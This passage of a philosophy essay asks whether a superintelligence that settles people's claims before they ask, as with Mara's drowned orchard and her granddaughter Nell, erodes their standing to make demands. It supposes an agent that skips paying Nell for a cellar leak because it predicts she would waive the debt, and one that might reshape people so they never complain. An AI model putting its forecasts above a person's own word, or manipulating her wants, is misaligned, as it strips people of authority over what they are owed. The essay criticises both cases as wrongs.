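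Most theorists assume that a duty to someone is an ordinary duty with something added, such as the other person's power to waive it. Gilbert (2025) rejects this assumption in a reply to the philosopher Frances Kamm. On her view, my duty to you is the same thing as your standing to demand the act, described from my side. However, Attie-Picker (2023), in *Against the Entitlement Model of Obligation*, denies that if one person is obligated to another, the other must have an entitlement.

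Gilbert's account is less helpful to Mara because Gilbert thinks this standing comes from joint commitments, such as promises and agreements. Each party can demand that the other comply because they imposed the commitment together. Gilbert conjectures that there is no other source, and accepts that we therefore have no moral rights of this kind against strangers, as Jonker (2020) notes in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*. Lena and Omar made an agreement, but Mara may never have agreed to anything with the superintelligence. If she didn't, on Gilbert's view she had no standing to demand anything from it, whether or not it anticipated her.

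Sreenivasan objects that property doesn't work like this. A landowner can demand that anyone keep off her land, yet it would be absurd to suppose that she has an agreement with everyone in the world. The objection fits Mara's case well because she lost an orchard.

### Nowheresville

Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, imagines Nowheresville, a world much like ours except that hardly anyone in it has rights. He makes it as pleasant as he can, with people who are as kind as human nature allows and who help one another out of compassion at least as much as we do.

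Feinberg then gives them duties, things they must do but don't owe to anyone else. Drivers must stop at red lights because the law requires it, but if two cars collide, neither driver has a "right to complain", no matter who was at fault. People must give to charity, though no poor person can claim the money as their due.

People in Nowheresville can also deserve things. If a servant does exceptional work, a good master will usually think it fitting to reward him. The servant will be grateful for a reward but won't feel aggrieved without one. Feinberg contrasts him with a New York cab driver, who thinks he has earned a tip and is owed it, and will angrily tell you so if you don't acknowledge it.

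Nowheresville still needs property, promises and marriages, which seem to require that people owe each other things. Feinberg addresses this problem with what he calls a "sovereign right-monopoly". In Hobbes's *Leviathan*, the sovereign has a duty to treat his subjects well, but he owes that duty to God. If he is cruel to them, he harms them without wronging them. He can repent as King David did after killing Uriah, by telling God "To Thee only have I sinned."

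Unlike Hobbes's subjects, people in Nowheresville have no rights against one another. They make promises to each other but owe it to God, or to a ruling elite, to keep them. Feinberg compares them to a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy is happy to apologise to his father but bitterly resents having to apologise to his brother, because that would mean admitting that his brother is someone he can wrong.

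A superintelligence could easily fit into this world. It might have strict duties about how to treat the people in Mara's valley but owe all of those duties to the company that built it, much as someone who borrows a car has a duty to the owner to look after it. The superintelligence would compensate Mara promptly and in full, but if it failed to, only the company could complain of being wronged.

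Feinberg mentions an arrangement that might suit Mara. When a man buys life insurance and names his wife as the beneficiary, she has a right to the money after his death, although the insurer never promised her anything. Feinberg thinks this is needlessly complicated as an account of marriage. But if the region's contract with the company named the inhabitants as the people the agent must compensate, Mara would have a claim of her own.

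According to Feinberg, what Nowheresville most conspicuously lacks is the activity of claiming. Its people may use force or trickery to get what they want, but it never occurs to them to demand it as their due. He distinguishes three things that we might mean by talking about claims:

- Making claim to something is demanding it as one's due, for example by presenting an IOU. Only the person entitled to the thing, or someone speaking for her, can do this.
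- Claiming that something is so is insisting that others take notice of it. Anybody can claim that an umbrella is yours, but only you or your representative can claim the umbrella.
- Having a claim is being in a position to do either of these things. Its holder may stay silent because she expects corrupt courts to ignore her, or because she doesn't know that she has it.

Mara had a claim she didn't know about. By the time she found out she had lost anything, the agent had already paid her.

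### Two ways to read Feinberg

Feinberg writes that "it is claiming that gives rights their special moral significance", and concludes that making claims contributes as much as anything to self-respect. If we take these remarks at face value, Mara needs to actually make demands sometimes. If a superintelligence settled everything in advance, she would still have claims, but they would lose most of their value.

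But between these remarks he suggests that human dignity may simply be "the recognizable capacity to assert claims", and that to respect someone is to think of her as "a potential maker of claims". On this reading it doesn't matter if Mara never makes a demand, as long as she can and the agent sees her as someone who can.

The second reading fits the rest of the paper better. The people of Nowheresville don't claim things because they have no notion of anything being due to them, so their silence is a symptom of what is wrong. Omar's silence on Tuesday is nothing like theirs. Feinberg says that people should claim their rights only in appropriate circumstances, such as when someone challenges them or takes too little notice of them, and that insisting on them the rest of the time is boorish. Someone whose rights everybody already respects therefore shows no lack of self-respect by keeping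 quiet, although she might lose the habit of speaking up.

Feinberg's later paper *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* also supports this reading. He says that from the point of view of our remote descendants, what we leave them is a matter of justice and of respect for their rights. People who will live five hundred years from now cannot ask us for anything today. If we owe them a habitable planet, we have to meet their claims before they can make them.

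*Claiming and rights*, a set of Pomona College class notes on Feinberg, points out that our duty not to torture people doesn't depend on whether they claim a right against it. The notes give this as a reason to doubt that claiming is central to rights. It is at least a reason to doubt that a right weakens when its holder doesn't need to claim it.

### Criticising instead of claiming

Green (2007), in *Claims and self-respect*, asks why people in Nowheresville would need to make claims to respect themselves, since they can still criticise. If someone dumps rubbish on my lawn, I can say loudly that he has broken the rules, even if I don't think of him as owing it to me to keep them. Making a claim wouldn't physically keep the rubbish off my lawn either.

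If Green is right, it might not matter much whether a superintelligence owes people anything, as long as they are free to criticise it. Mara could publish a report showing that it had misjudged the drought, and her neighbours could meet to discuss its errors.

Notes from later classes at Pomona College record a student's reply that criticising means standing up for the rules, while claiming means standing up for yourself. Mara's neighbours could have written the same report, as could an auditor from another country with no stake in the matter. None of them would have been saying that the agent owes it to Mara to put things right.

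Another student in the Pomona College notes replied that people in Nowheresville can be angry with someone who hurts them but cannot resent him for wronging them. The notes do not settle whether self-respect requires resentment, and they mention that Nietzsche thought we would be better off without resentment.

The objection is stronger when it concerns people who have never heard of rights. As the Pomona College notes say, such people would not obviously think less of themselves for lacking rights, whereas people who believed that others had rights and they did not would think themselves inferior. Mara would be closer to the second group. She makes claims against her neighbours all the time, and she would notice if the agent that controlled her water treated her as someone it could not wrong.

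### Telling a payment from a gift

Suppose that on Tuesday Lena had instead put a hundred dollars in Omar's birthday card. He would have the same amount of money, but she would still owe him a hundred dollars on Friday. To settle a debt, a debtor has to hand over the money as payment. If the superintelligence meant the new orchard as a gift, it has not yet compensated Mara, even if the orchard is worth more than the one she lost.

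The deed would look the same either way, but what the agent did next could reveal the difference.

- Mara refuses the new orchard. Someone whose gift comes back can let the matter drop. An agent that owed her compensation would still owe it, and would have to find out what she would accept.
- Mara complains that the new orchard does not make up for the old one. Feinberg's masters could call this ungrateful. An agent that owed her compensation would have to show that it had given enough, or give more.
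- The agent makes an error, and the deed covers only half the land it meant to give her. Half a gift is still a gift, but half a payment leaves the other half owing, even if Mara never notices.
- Mara tells the agent that it need not compensate her. If it owed her compensation, she has released it from a duty. If it was making a gift, she has only told it what she would prefer, and it can weigh that against what it thinks is good for her.

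Feinberg says that a person can have a claim strong enough to deserve a fair hearing even if it turns out to be invalid. So even if the agent were certain that the new orchard was ample, and were right, it would still have to consider Mara's argument that it wasn't.

A generous agent might pass some of these tests without thinking that it owed Mara anything. It could send her a second deed because it disliked seeing her unhappy. An agent that owed all its duties to the company that built it would be even harder to detect, because it would correct the error in the deed as promptly as an agent that owed the correction to Mara.

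Jonker identifies the person to whom a duty is owed by who should get an apology and any redress if it is broken, and who can forgive the breach without waiting for anyone else to do so. Demanding and blaming are not reliable signs, because other people can do both. If I am having coffee with you and decide not to help Stephanie move house as I promised, you can tell me to go just as she could, but she is the one I should apologize to if I don't.

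Jonker's example comes from the film *Amazing Grace*. The Duke of Clarence runs out of cash at cards and offers to stake his slave, and William Wilberforce walks out in disgust. Wilberforce might eventually forgive the Duke, but he should first consider whether the slave has, while the slave can forgive the Duke without considering whether Wilberforce has.

We could therefore watch what the agent does after a mistake. If it apologised to the company and considered the matter closed, it would be like the boy who says sorry only to his father. Jonker similarly argues that if you wrong a child too young to understand an apology, it is not enough to tell him once he has grown up that you already apologised to his mother.

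The waiver test may not work for every claim. *Addressing the Addressive Theory of Rights* (Bowen 2021) describes the simplest version of the will theory, on which Ann owes it to Ben to meet him if and only if Ben can waive her duty. Jonker thinks that this leaves out some duties. A person cannot release others from the duty not to enslave her, partly because people in danger of slavery are especially likely to consent under pressure. Yet anyone who enslaved her would obviously wrong her. So if the agent refused a waiver, it might be protecting a claim that people should not be able to give up. That would be a poor excuse in the case of an orchard, and if the agent used it whenever Mara tried to release it from a duty, it would be treating her as a child.

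Sreenivasan remarks that demanding something can be seen as pointedly choosing not to waive it. Saying nothing is less pointed but also leaves the duty in force. If the agent would have stopped had Mara told it to, she had some control over what it owed her even while she kept quiet.

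## The view that constant anticipation erodes standing

Omar loses nothing when Lena repays him early once. But suppose the superintelligence in Mara's valley keeps settling everything in advance for everybody for fifty years, and Mara's granddaughter Nell has never had to ask it for anything. It is natural to feel that Nell lacks something Mara had, even if no single payment took it from her.

Nell may have no occasion to make a demand, or may never have learned to make or answer one. The agent may have formed a habit of acting on forecasts of her decisions without waiting for her to decide. Or the agent and her neighbours may have stopped seeing her as someone who can make demands. All of these could be true at once, but only some would take away her authority.

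### Asking for what is already coming

In *What is a Speech Act?* (1965), the philosopher John Searle tried to list all the conditions for making a promise properly. One is that it must not be obvious to both people that the speaker will do the thing anyway. A happily married man who promises his wife that he won't desert her in the next week will probably worry her. Searle thought many other kinds of utterance need a point in the same way. If I ask someone to do what he is obviously about to do, my request is "pointless and to that extent defective".

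In his later work, Searle held that requests and commands have the same purpose, which is to get the hearer to do something. Demands presumably share this purpose. A critic of anticipation could then argue as follows.

1. To demand something is, at least in part, to try to get the other person to do it.
2. Such an attempt is defective if both people can see that the other will do it anyway.
3. After fifty years, Nell and the agent can both see that it will do whatever it owes her.
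4. So any demand she made for her due would be defective.
5. A power that nobody could ever properly exercise is not a power at all.

The argument does not apply to Mara. She did not know that compensation was coming, so if she had demanded it before it arrived, her demand would have had a point. Nell's demands are pointless only because the agent has such a good record.

The problem with the word "defective" is that a defective demand might still be valid. One passage in Searle suggests otherwise, because he orders his rules so that saying "I promise" counts as taking on an obligation only if it was not already obvious that the speaker would do the thing. In that case the married man has promised nothing, and if he leaves on Thursday, his wife cannot complain that he broke his word. But surely she can, because his promise to stay bound him even though it was pointless when he made it.

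Orders are even less of a problem. The only such condition Searle mentions for an order is that the speaker must have authority over the hearer, though he doesn't offer a complete list. A sergeant can order soldiers to start a march they were obviously about to start. They are then under orders, and a soldier who wanders off halfway has disobeyed the sergeant. Nell's demand could have a similar use, because it would put on record that she was not waiving anything.

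The last step is also doubtful. A glass packed in foam won't break if dropped, but it is still fragile and could break once unpacked. Similarly, Nell's demands would have a point again as soon as the agent missed a payment, and she would not need any new authority to make them.

Some powers do lapse because nobody uses them. The British monarch last refused assent to a bill in 1708, and many people think no monarch could properly do so now. Monarchs still disliked some bills, but Parliament and the public came to expect assent every time, and eventually to treat a refusal as out of the question. Something similar could happen to Nell, but it would result from other people's attitudes rather than a shortage of occasions.

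### A forecast is not a decision

The agent misjudges a valve, and a little water gets into Nell's cellar. It owes her a small sum for the damage, but it correctly predicts that she would tell it not to bother if it asked, so it doesn't pay her. Here the agent uses a forecast to avoid an obligation, rather than to meet one as it did with Mara.

*Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) describes someone who asks to borrow a car to catch a flight. The owner's consent releases him from an obligation not to take it. If he had taken the car because he was sure she would agree, he would still have been under that obligation. Philosophers disagree about whether the owner has to communicate her consent or need only make up her mind. A forecast that she would agree isn't consent on either view, because she hasn't made up her mind yet.

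The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about contracts. Suppose that on Monday I would have sold you a painting for a hundred dollars because I didn't know its value. On Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make me sell it to you on Wednesday because I would have agreed on Monday. A superintelligence could avoid this mistake by predicting what I would decide if I knew all the facts. But it would then be relying on the decisions of an imaginary, better-informed person, which are even less mine.

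Peter Vallentyne gives hypothetical decisions some weight. He argues that whether someone has infringed a right depends on the holder's actual consent or refusal, what she would have consented to, and how the act affects her interests. On an account like this, the agent's accurate forecast might count in its favour, but the agent would still have to take into account anything Nell actually said.

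But if the forecast is right, it may be hard to see why she should care. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, offers an explanation. Predictions can tell us what other people will do without creating the obligation that a promise does, so Owens doubts the view, held by most philosophers, that promises are useful because they give us this information. Suppose you will enjoy a party only if I stay away. I assure you that I will, since my doctor says a vaccine will keep me in bed for two days. If the doctor turns out to be wrong, I may owe you a warning, but I am free to go. If I had instead assured you by saying that I'd decided to stay away, I might well be obliged to, even though my intentions are a less reliable guide than medical fact.

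Owens concludes that people also have what he calls an authority interest, an interest in having it be up to them what another person must do. If you promise me a lift home, I can insist on it for any reason, good or bad, even if the walk would do me good. He tests the idea by imagining a world of decent people who give proper weight to one another's interests and whose stated plans are reliable. If the purpose of promises were to supply information, they would add little in this world, but Owens thinks these people would still want them. He writes "I want the right to decide," and having others decide correctly would not satisfy him.

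A benevolent superintelligence would be more decent and reliable than anybody in that imaginary world, but if Owens is right, this doesn't make Nell's authority pointless. He also remarks that someone who harms you gives you a choice between insisting on compensation and releasing him from it, even if neither of you wants you to have it. The leak gave Nell a choice of this kind, which the agent made for her.

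Owens gives less support to the complaint about early payment. He describes an interest in having the right to decide, and denies that it is an interest in one's decisions controlling what happens. His example is a smoker who judges that he ought to give up and knows he will probably fail, but still wants the matter to be his to judge. An agent that always paid Nell before she spoke could leave this interest untouched, because she could have released the agent and didn't. Anyone who thinks she also needs to actually make decisions needs a further argument.

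Owens later used the term "bare wronging" for an act that wrongs someone without going against any human interest, according to a review of his 2012 book *Shaping the Normative Landscape* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If an unreliable friend promises to repay a loan, and the lender neither expects the money nor cares about it, the friend still wrongs the lender by not repaying. The agent's silence about the cellar seems to be a bare wronging.

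The book also describes an interest in controlling when blame is warranted, which explains why people need a way to forgive. Suppose the agent foresees in February that Nell will forgive it by April. It still cannot treat itself as forgiven in February, when she is angry and has every right to be.

### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors face a real version of this problem when a patient is unconscious. They usually ask her relatives what she would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), pooled 16 studies and found that such surrogates were right only about 68 percent of the time. Some bioethicists have therefore proposed a "patient preference predictor", a program that would use what similar people say they want to estimate what a patient would choose. More recent proposals would train a language model on the patient's own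 writings.

Critics object that what similar people want may have nothing to do with the patient's own reasons. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood because of her faith would not be reassured to learn that a computer had reached the same answer from her age and postcode. Defenders reply that the patient can't decide, so somebody has to guess, and she would presumably prefer the guess to be right.

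That is a good reply, but it depends on her being unable to speak. A surgeon with a perfect predictor could not give that reply after operating on a waking patient without asking her. Nell is awake, and the agent could have sent her a message.

Much depends on how the agent responds if she finds out about the leak and asks for the money anyway. If the agent pays, its forecast was only a default, and she still decides whether to waive the debt. If it replies that she had effectively waived the debt, it is putting its forecast above what she says. One such reply would violate her authority without ending it, just as a thief does not become the owner of what he takes. But if it became an accepted rule that forecasts outrank a person's own word, whoever made the forecasts would in effect hold the power to waive debts.

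### Remedies that nobody has chosen yet

The forecast about the cellar concerned something definite, but other claims are vaguer. After a worse accident, the agent might owe Nell a remedy of her choice, such as a repair, a sum of money or a public admission of fault. Until she chooses, it doesn't owe her any particular one of these.

The agent may be able to foresee her choice, but the choice may depend on how it asks. She might take the money if she got a letter, but want a public admission if she had first talked to others whose houses had flooded. The agent knows both of these things, but it can't simply follow her wishes, because it determines which answer she gives when it decides how to ask.

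Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that groups have this problem all the time. In their view, no collective will exists apart from some procedure for finding it. People may vote differently in public than in secret, for instance, and neither vote is obviously the real one. Even when everybody's preferences are fixed, the method of counting can decide the result, as in their example of seven people ranking three options.

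| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

If only first choices count, *a* wins with four votes out of seven. If each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, *b* wins by nine points to eight. So if the agent owed seven households a single shared remedy, it could know each household's preferences perfectly and still not know which remedy to provide. It could try to predict which counting method the households would choose, but that is another group decision, and its outcome may also depend on the procedure.

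Revel and Pénigaud recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a supercomputer briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country. They think AI could usefully summarise what people believe and where they disagree, so long as the summaries inform decisions without binding anyone.

Nell could also make herself impossible to satisfy in advance. If she may choose her remedy after seeing what the agent has sent, she can resolve to choose something else. The agent will foresee this, but whatever it sends will be wrong, and more intelligence wouldn't help because she chooses last. Revel and Pénigaud open with a line from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* that expresses this mood, "Who wants to want according to a little table?" Few people would keep this up for long, and someone who refuses a remedy out of spite has only a weak grievance. Still,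 an agent cannot perfectly anticipate people while also leaving them a real choice at the end.

### Growing up without having to ask

On Darwall's view, people have standing because they have second-personal competence. If anticipation destroyed that competence, it would destroy their standing, not just their opportunity to use it.

People acquire this competence largely by dealing with each other. A girl takes her brother's toy, and a parent makes her give it back and apologise. She learns that her brother can insist on things. When he takes something of hers, she learns to insist in turn. If someone had quietly replaced each toy before its owner noticed, neither child would have learned much.

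Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (1840), feared that something like this could happen to a whole country. He expected democratic nations to be ruled by guardians rather than old-fashioned tyrants, under a government that "foresees and supplies their necessities" and manages their main concerns. Such a government would resemble a parent, except that it would try to keep people in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. It would make free choice less useful and therefore less frequent, until people gradually lost the ability to think and act for themselves.

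Tocqueville did not think elections would prevent this. He expected people who had stopped running their own affairs to vote for their guardians every few years, go back to being looked after, and become steadily worse at choosing. He suspected freedom was more necessary in small matters than in great ones, because people meet small matters every day. If he was right, a vote on the agent's charter once a decade would not help Nell much as long as the agent dealt with every blocked drain before she noticed it.

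Tocqueville's guardians also differ from the agent in ways that make his prediction less worrying. They cover society with petty rules, and the people under them hardly know anyone beyond their family and friends. Nell may live under very few rules and have plenty of neighbours. Tocqueville also had no example of such a government to study.

There is now some direct evidence that people can lose a skill by relying on AI. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed.

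Nell's case is closer to that of a student who never learned a skill. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), gave high-school students in Turkey access to a chatbot while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better on the practice problems, but when they later took an exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had one. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely removed this harm. The harm therefore seems to have come from the kind of help students received rather than from receiving help at all.

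Neither study measured anything like the ability to make a demand. Spotting a growth takes constant practice, but recognising that someone has wronged you takes little, and most ten-year-olds can do it. Nell would also keep practising with other people. When her brother borrows her bicycle and forgets to return it, she can use what she learns from arguing with him in a dispute with the agent. She would lose this practice only if the agent also settled everything between people, by returning the bicycle overnight and paying off debts before anyone fell out over them. The harm therefore depends on how much of people's lives the agent manages.

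It's also doubtful that people who have everything done for them forget how to complain. The heirs of rich families have often grown up with servants who anticipated their wishes, and they aren't known for keeping their complaints to themselves. Competence also requires accepting that other people can make demands of you, and they may be worse at that. If an agent gave Nell whatever she was due and never asked her to account for anything, she might become an adult who is very good at complaining but can't easily accept being in the wrong.

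Nell is most likely to lose skill in pressing a claim. She may not know what records to ask for, or may give up after the first polite refusal. But a person can be bad at this and still understand that somebody owes her something. Even if Nell had never learned that much, she might learn it within weeks of having to deal with people who made demands of her. It would be harsh to say that she had no standing in the meantime, particularly if the agent was the reason she had not learned. A guardian who keeps a child out of school can't reasonably cite the child's ignorance as a reason to remain her guardian.

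### When a complaint looks like a fault

Nell's neighbours have lived under the agent as long as she has. If she says that it treated her badly, they may assume that she is unwell, because they believe it would already have corrected any real wrong. The agent may likewise treat her complaint as information about her. It expected her to be satisfied, so it concludes that its model of her was wrong and corrects it. That may well improve her treatment in future, but neither the agent nor her neighbours have answered her complaint.

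Anticipation makes it easy to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we see people as things to manage, because to predict someone well, the agent has to see her behaviour as the effect of causes. But people who know each other well can predict each other constantly without adopting this attitude. A man who brings his wife her coffee before she asks still sees her as someone who can complain about it.

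Carter, who bases equal status on a threshold, also gives a reason to think that a superintelligence's kind of knowledge could be disrespectful in itself. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), he argued that once we know someone has the minimum capacities of an agent, respect requires us to treat her as opaque, which means not examining how much of each capacity she has.

Carter's point seems to be that assessments of people's abilities should not determine how we treat people whose standing is equal. A ban on knowing such things seems too strict. Teachers know which of their former pupils were quick and which were slow, and they can still treat them as equals at a town meeting. A superintelligence could not comply with such a ban, because it could not predict whether Nell would notice a gap in an explanation without knowing, in effect, how sharp she is.

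The agent could then anticipate some things without disrespect. It can predict that Nell will want a south-facing field, because this doesn't require judging how well she thinks. But it would be wrong for the agent to let Nell choose from three remedies and give her neighbour a finished settlement because it thought he was bad at making choices. It would also be wrong to give a fuller account of its mistakes to people clever enough to discover them.

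In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) answers the objection that opacity respect would rule out the ordinary assessments people make of each other. He distinguishes two versions of the idea. In the first, only the state owes people this respect. In the second, individuals also owe it to each other, but only regarding their most basic capacities as agents, while the state must avoid judging certain further capacities too. An agent that controls a region's water is much more like a government department than a private individual, so the stricter requirements would presumably apply to it in either version.

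A different approach to equal respect might even favour the agent. *Respect as an Object of Equal Distribution* contrasts Carter's view with that of Galeotti, for whom equal respect is an act that recognises each person as an individual. Mara's package was highly individual, since the agent fitted it to her wants and temperament, but recognising someone as an individual surely also involves listening to her.

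A much worse way to settle demands in advance is to change the person so that she never makes them. An agent that could work out what would satisfy Nell could probably also work out how to make her easier to satisfy. In *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, Bennett uses Carter's idea to argue that forcing brain interventions on offenders fails to respect them. The objection seems stronger when the person has done nothing wrong and her complaint is justified.

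### Whether standing can survive without recognition

Darwall holds that even universal disrespect could not destroy the dignity of persons. If he is right, Nell keeps her authority even if the agent and all her neighbours have forgotten it.

Other philosophers think that at least some authority depends on what people recognise. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Owens agrees with those who say that the power to promise exists only if it is socially recognised. Healey gives the example of a harmless trespass, which on Owens's account is a wrong only where people have a convention of property rights. If nobody in the valley had cared about ownership for a generation, because the agent supplied whatever anyone needed, Nell might have no grounds for complaint when it dug up a field that her grandmother would have called hers.

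This doesn't make all her authority a matter of convention. Trampling a person is different from trampling a field that nobody regards as anyone's. The woman with the trodden foot can demand that the man move even if they come from countries that share no customs. So fading recognition could remove claims that depend on a practice, such as property and promising, while leaving more basic claims in place. Carter's position is somewhere between Darwall's and Owens's, because it holds that a community ought to construct equal status and would be wrong to let it lapse.

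*The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect* (Humphries, 2021) suggests a less gloomy possibility. On this view, whether a state respects people depends largely on their actual position in relation to it, and not only on how it regards them. Nell's neighbours may think that only cranks complain, but if anyone can still halt the pumps by filing an objection, Nell has kept much of what matters.

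### The day nothing arrives

Suppose the agent makes a mistake and doesn't notice. A pipe bursts and ruins Nell's house, and for the first time in fifty years, no explanation or redress arrives.

If Nell has only lacked occasions to make a demand, she now has one, and her demand is as good as Mara's would have been. If the agent refuses to pay because it predicts that she would have waived the debt, it wrongs her by ignoring authority she has had all along. She would have lost that part of her authority only if people had come to accept that the agent's forecasts rightly outrank her own word, and Darwall would deny that acceptance alone could take it away.

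If she looks at the water and can't see that anyone owes her anything, even after someone has patiently explained it, then on Darwall's view she has lost her standing itself. Someone else would have to make her claims for her. This is the most far-reaching kind of erosion, but also the least likely to become complete, as long as people can still argue with each other.

She may instead complain at once and find that the whole street thinks she is being strange. If her right to the house depended on property rules that nobody upholds anymore, she may have lost that claim. She still has the authority to ask why nobody warned her, because it doesn't depend on those rules, but she may have trouble finding anyone to back her up.

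## The view that a superior should hold back so that demands can be made

The superintelligence in Nell's valley could prevent much of this by doing less. If it sometimes waited for people to speak before it settled things, they would have chances to make demands and would get practice in making them. Some decisions would still be theirs, and their neighbours would not find complaints odd. On this view, humans can keep their standing under a much more capable agent as long as the agent leaves them chances to use that standing.

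If the agent holds back so that people can make demands, they may have to wait for things it could have given them at once. Philosophers of religion have examined this trade-off in detail, because believers ask God for things he already knows they need.

### Asking someone who already knows

Petitionary prayer asks God for something, rather than thanking or praising him. *Petitionary Prayer* (Stump, 1979) sets out roughly the following argument that such prayer is pointless.

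1. A perfectly good being makes the world better whenever it can, and never makes it worse if it can avoid doing so.
2. An all-knowing and all-powerful being can always make the world better and avoid making it worse.
3. Granting a request would make the world either better or worse.
4. If it would make the world better, God will do the thing whether or not anybody prays. If it would make the world worse, he won't do it at all.
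5. So praying for things changes nothing.

If we replace God with a benevolent superintelligence, this becomes an argument that the superintelligence should anticipate everything. Caleb Cohoe's *God, Causality, and Petitionary Prayer* (2014) extends the argument to anything creatures might bring about by asking or acting. If the more capable party should do every good thing it can, the superintelligence should also prune Mara's trees and write to her friends for her. Few people would accept that, so the argument is probably flawed.

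Stump argues that even an all-powerful being can't always make the world better by itself, because some goods, such as friendship with God, depend on what people freely do. She thinks that in such an unequal friendship, the weaker party may be so overwhelmed that he loses his own tastes and will, or he may become spoiled, like some members of royal families, and treat his friend as a "personal power source". Having to ask for help protects him from both dangers, because he must admit that he needs help, which he can't be sure of getting, and any help he gets is help he decided to seek.

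Stump compares this to a teacher who notices that a student is putting off a paper. If the student asks for help with planning his time, the teacher can give it. But if the teacher phones him at home with a timetable, the student will probably say something like "Who asked you?", and Stump considers this a healthy response. A student who meekly accepted the timetable would be on his way to becoming passive. When the superintelligence chose Mara's new orchard for her, it behaved much like the teacher who phones with a timetable.

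Stump also considers people who don't ask. She imagines a father whose child is so cut off from the world that he doesn't know he has a father. She thinks a good father would meet this child's needs unasked, but would also make enabling the child to ask one of his first priorities. A superintelligence that followed this advice would keep looking after people who had never learned to make demands, while teaching them what it owed them and how to complain.

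Prayer differs from a demand because a person who prays is usually asking for a gift, and a giver may choose when to give. If the superintelligence owes Mara compensation for a drowned orchard, waiting until she asks may mean paying late. Some loans fall due only when the lender calls them in, but nobody would assume this about a debt like Mara's. Stump's reasoning therefore applies better to the form the compensation takes than to whether the superintelligence should pay it.

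### Help that should not wait

The main objection to Stump is that a good God would not withhold important things just because nobody had asked for them. *The Puzzle of Petitionary Prayer* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder, 2010) discusses a version derived from the philosopher David Basinger. This version distinguishes basic goods, such as food, shelter and freedom from severe pain, from discretionary goods, such as toys and sunny days. A mother might wait for her son to ask for a book about spiders, because that gives him more say in what he reads, but she would not wait for him to ask for dinner.

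The Howard-Snyders agree that it would be monstrous for God to let people starve just so that they would pray. But they think he might have other reasons, unknown to us, for permitting the suffering, and in that case he could let relief depend on prayer without being monstrous. A superintelligence could use this defence only if it had such reasons, and the people suffering could fairly ask to hear them.

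The objection is even stronger when one person's relief depends on what somebody else asks for. *Petitionary Prayer*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Scott Davison's 2017 book, reports H. D. Lewis's complaint that recovery from illness should not depend on something as haphazard as whether anyone prays for you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Petitionary Prayer* mentions the related worry that God would be using the sick person as a means to an end. In *God and Prayer*, Davison (2022) finds that each of the main defences of petitionary prayer works in some cases, but he doubts that any could justify withholding something serious from one person because another failed to ask.

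Asking can also burden people who are able to ask. Davison (2011), in *On the Puzzle of Petitionary Prayer*, points out that if people deserve credit for prayers that succeed, they may also deserve blame for not praying well enough, and that believing this causes a lot of heartache. Similarly, if the agent compensated only people who filed a claim, shy people would lose out and their neighbours might blame them for it.

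Davison's 2017 book offers a more limited defence. According to Journal of Biblical and Theological Studies' *Petitionary Prayer*, he argues that people who pray authorise God to do things that might otherwise be inappropriate. Reading Religion's *Petitionary Prayer* explains that on this account God waits for the recipient to ask before providing goods that require permission, but provides some other important goods unasked. Davison presents this as one way of reading Stump, in which God waits because he respects people's autonomy and not just because waiting has good effects on them.

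This version fits Nell best because it does not assume that she is easily spoiled or overwhelmed. The reviewer in Reading Religion objects that people often appreciate a gift less if they had to request it, as with flowers on Valentine's Day. But flowers don't usually require permission. Most people would be much less pleased by a haircut they hadn't agreed to, even from someone who knew exactly what would suit them.

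A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also describes a variant in which God may act without a person's permission if he knows the person would have given it. This variant would do little for Nell, because the agent could go back to acting on its forecasts of what she would say.

### Forms of restraint

An agent that wanted to leave people room to make demands could hold back in several ways, which differ a good deal in what they protect and what must be given up.

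The agent could give notice. If it had told Mara in spring that it planned to flood the valley in autumn, she could have objected, moved her younger trees, or argued for a different valley. Giving notice has little downside when the agent sees a problem early, but the agent still makes the decision.

The superintelligence could ask the person affected and do what they say. This suits Mara's choice of a new orchard, but not the flood itself, because any one resident could then leave twelve villages without water by refusing.

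The agent could leave some matters for people to settle among themselves, such as who may moor a boat on the new lake. This sacrifices the least good when the options are equally good overall. Hoffman (1985), in *On Petitionary Prayer*, imagines a boy who prays for a jack-knife and gets it. His sister then cuts her finger on it, and her unhappiness exactly cancels out his pleasure. The world is neither better nor worse for the knife, so God could let the boy's prayer decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Thornton objects that if God is neutral about whether your broken arm heals, you should be neutral too. But the boy and his sister would hardly be neutral about the knife, even if the total comes out the same. Likewise, Nell and her neighbours may care very much about the moorings even when the agent has no reason to prefer one arrangement to another.

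It could answer when challenged, which means giving its actual reasons and being ready to change its mind.

Finally, the agent could accept the ruling of a forum, such as a court or a panel of residents, even when it thought the ruling was wrong. This is the most demanding option for the agent, because it will sometimes have to do what it believes is worse. It also gives Mara the most power, since the forum can rule in her favor even if the agent still disagrees with her.

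### A thousand claims

Suppose a flood damages the property of 1,000 residents. The agent can settle every claim immediately by forecasting what each resident would choose, and its forecasts are right for 990 of them. It can instead ask everyone first, which delays every settlement by a month but, we assume, avoids all the mistakes. The table compares these two policies with two compromises.

| Policy | Wrong settlements | Total months of waiting |
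|---|---|---|
| Settle everything at once | 10 | 0 |
| Ask everyone first | 0 | 1,000 |
| Settle at once and correct mistakes within two months | 10, all temporary | 20 |
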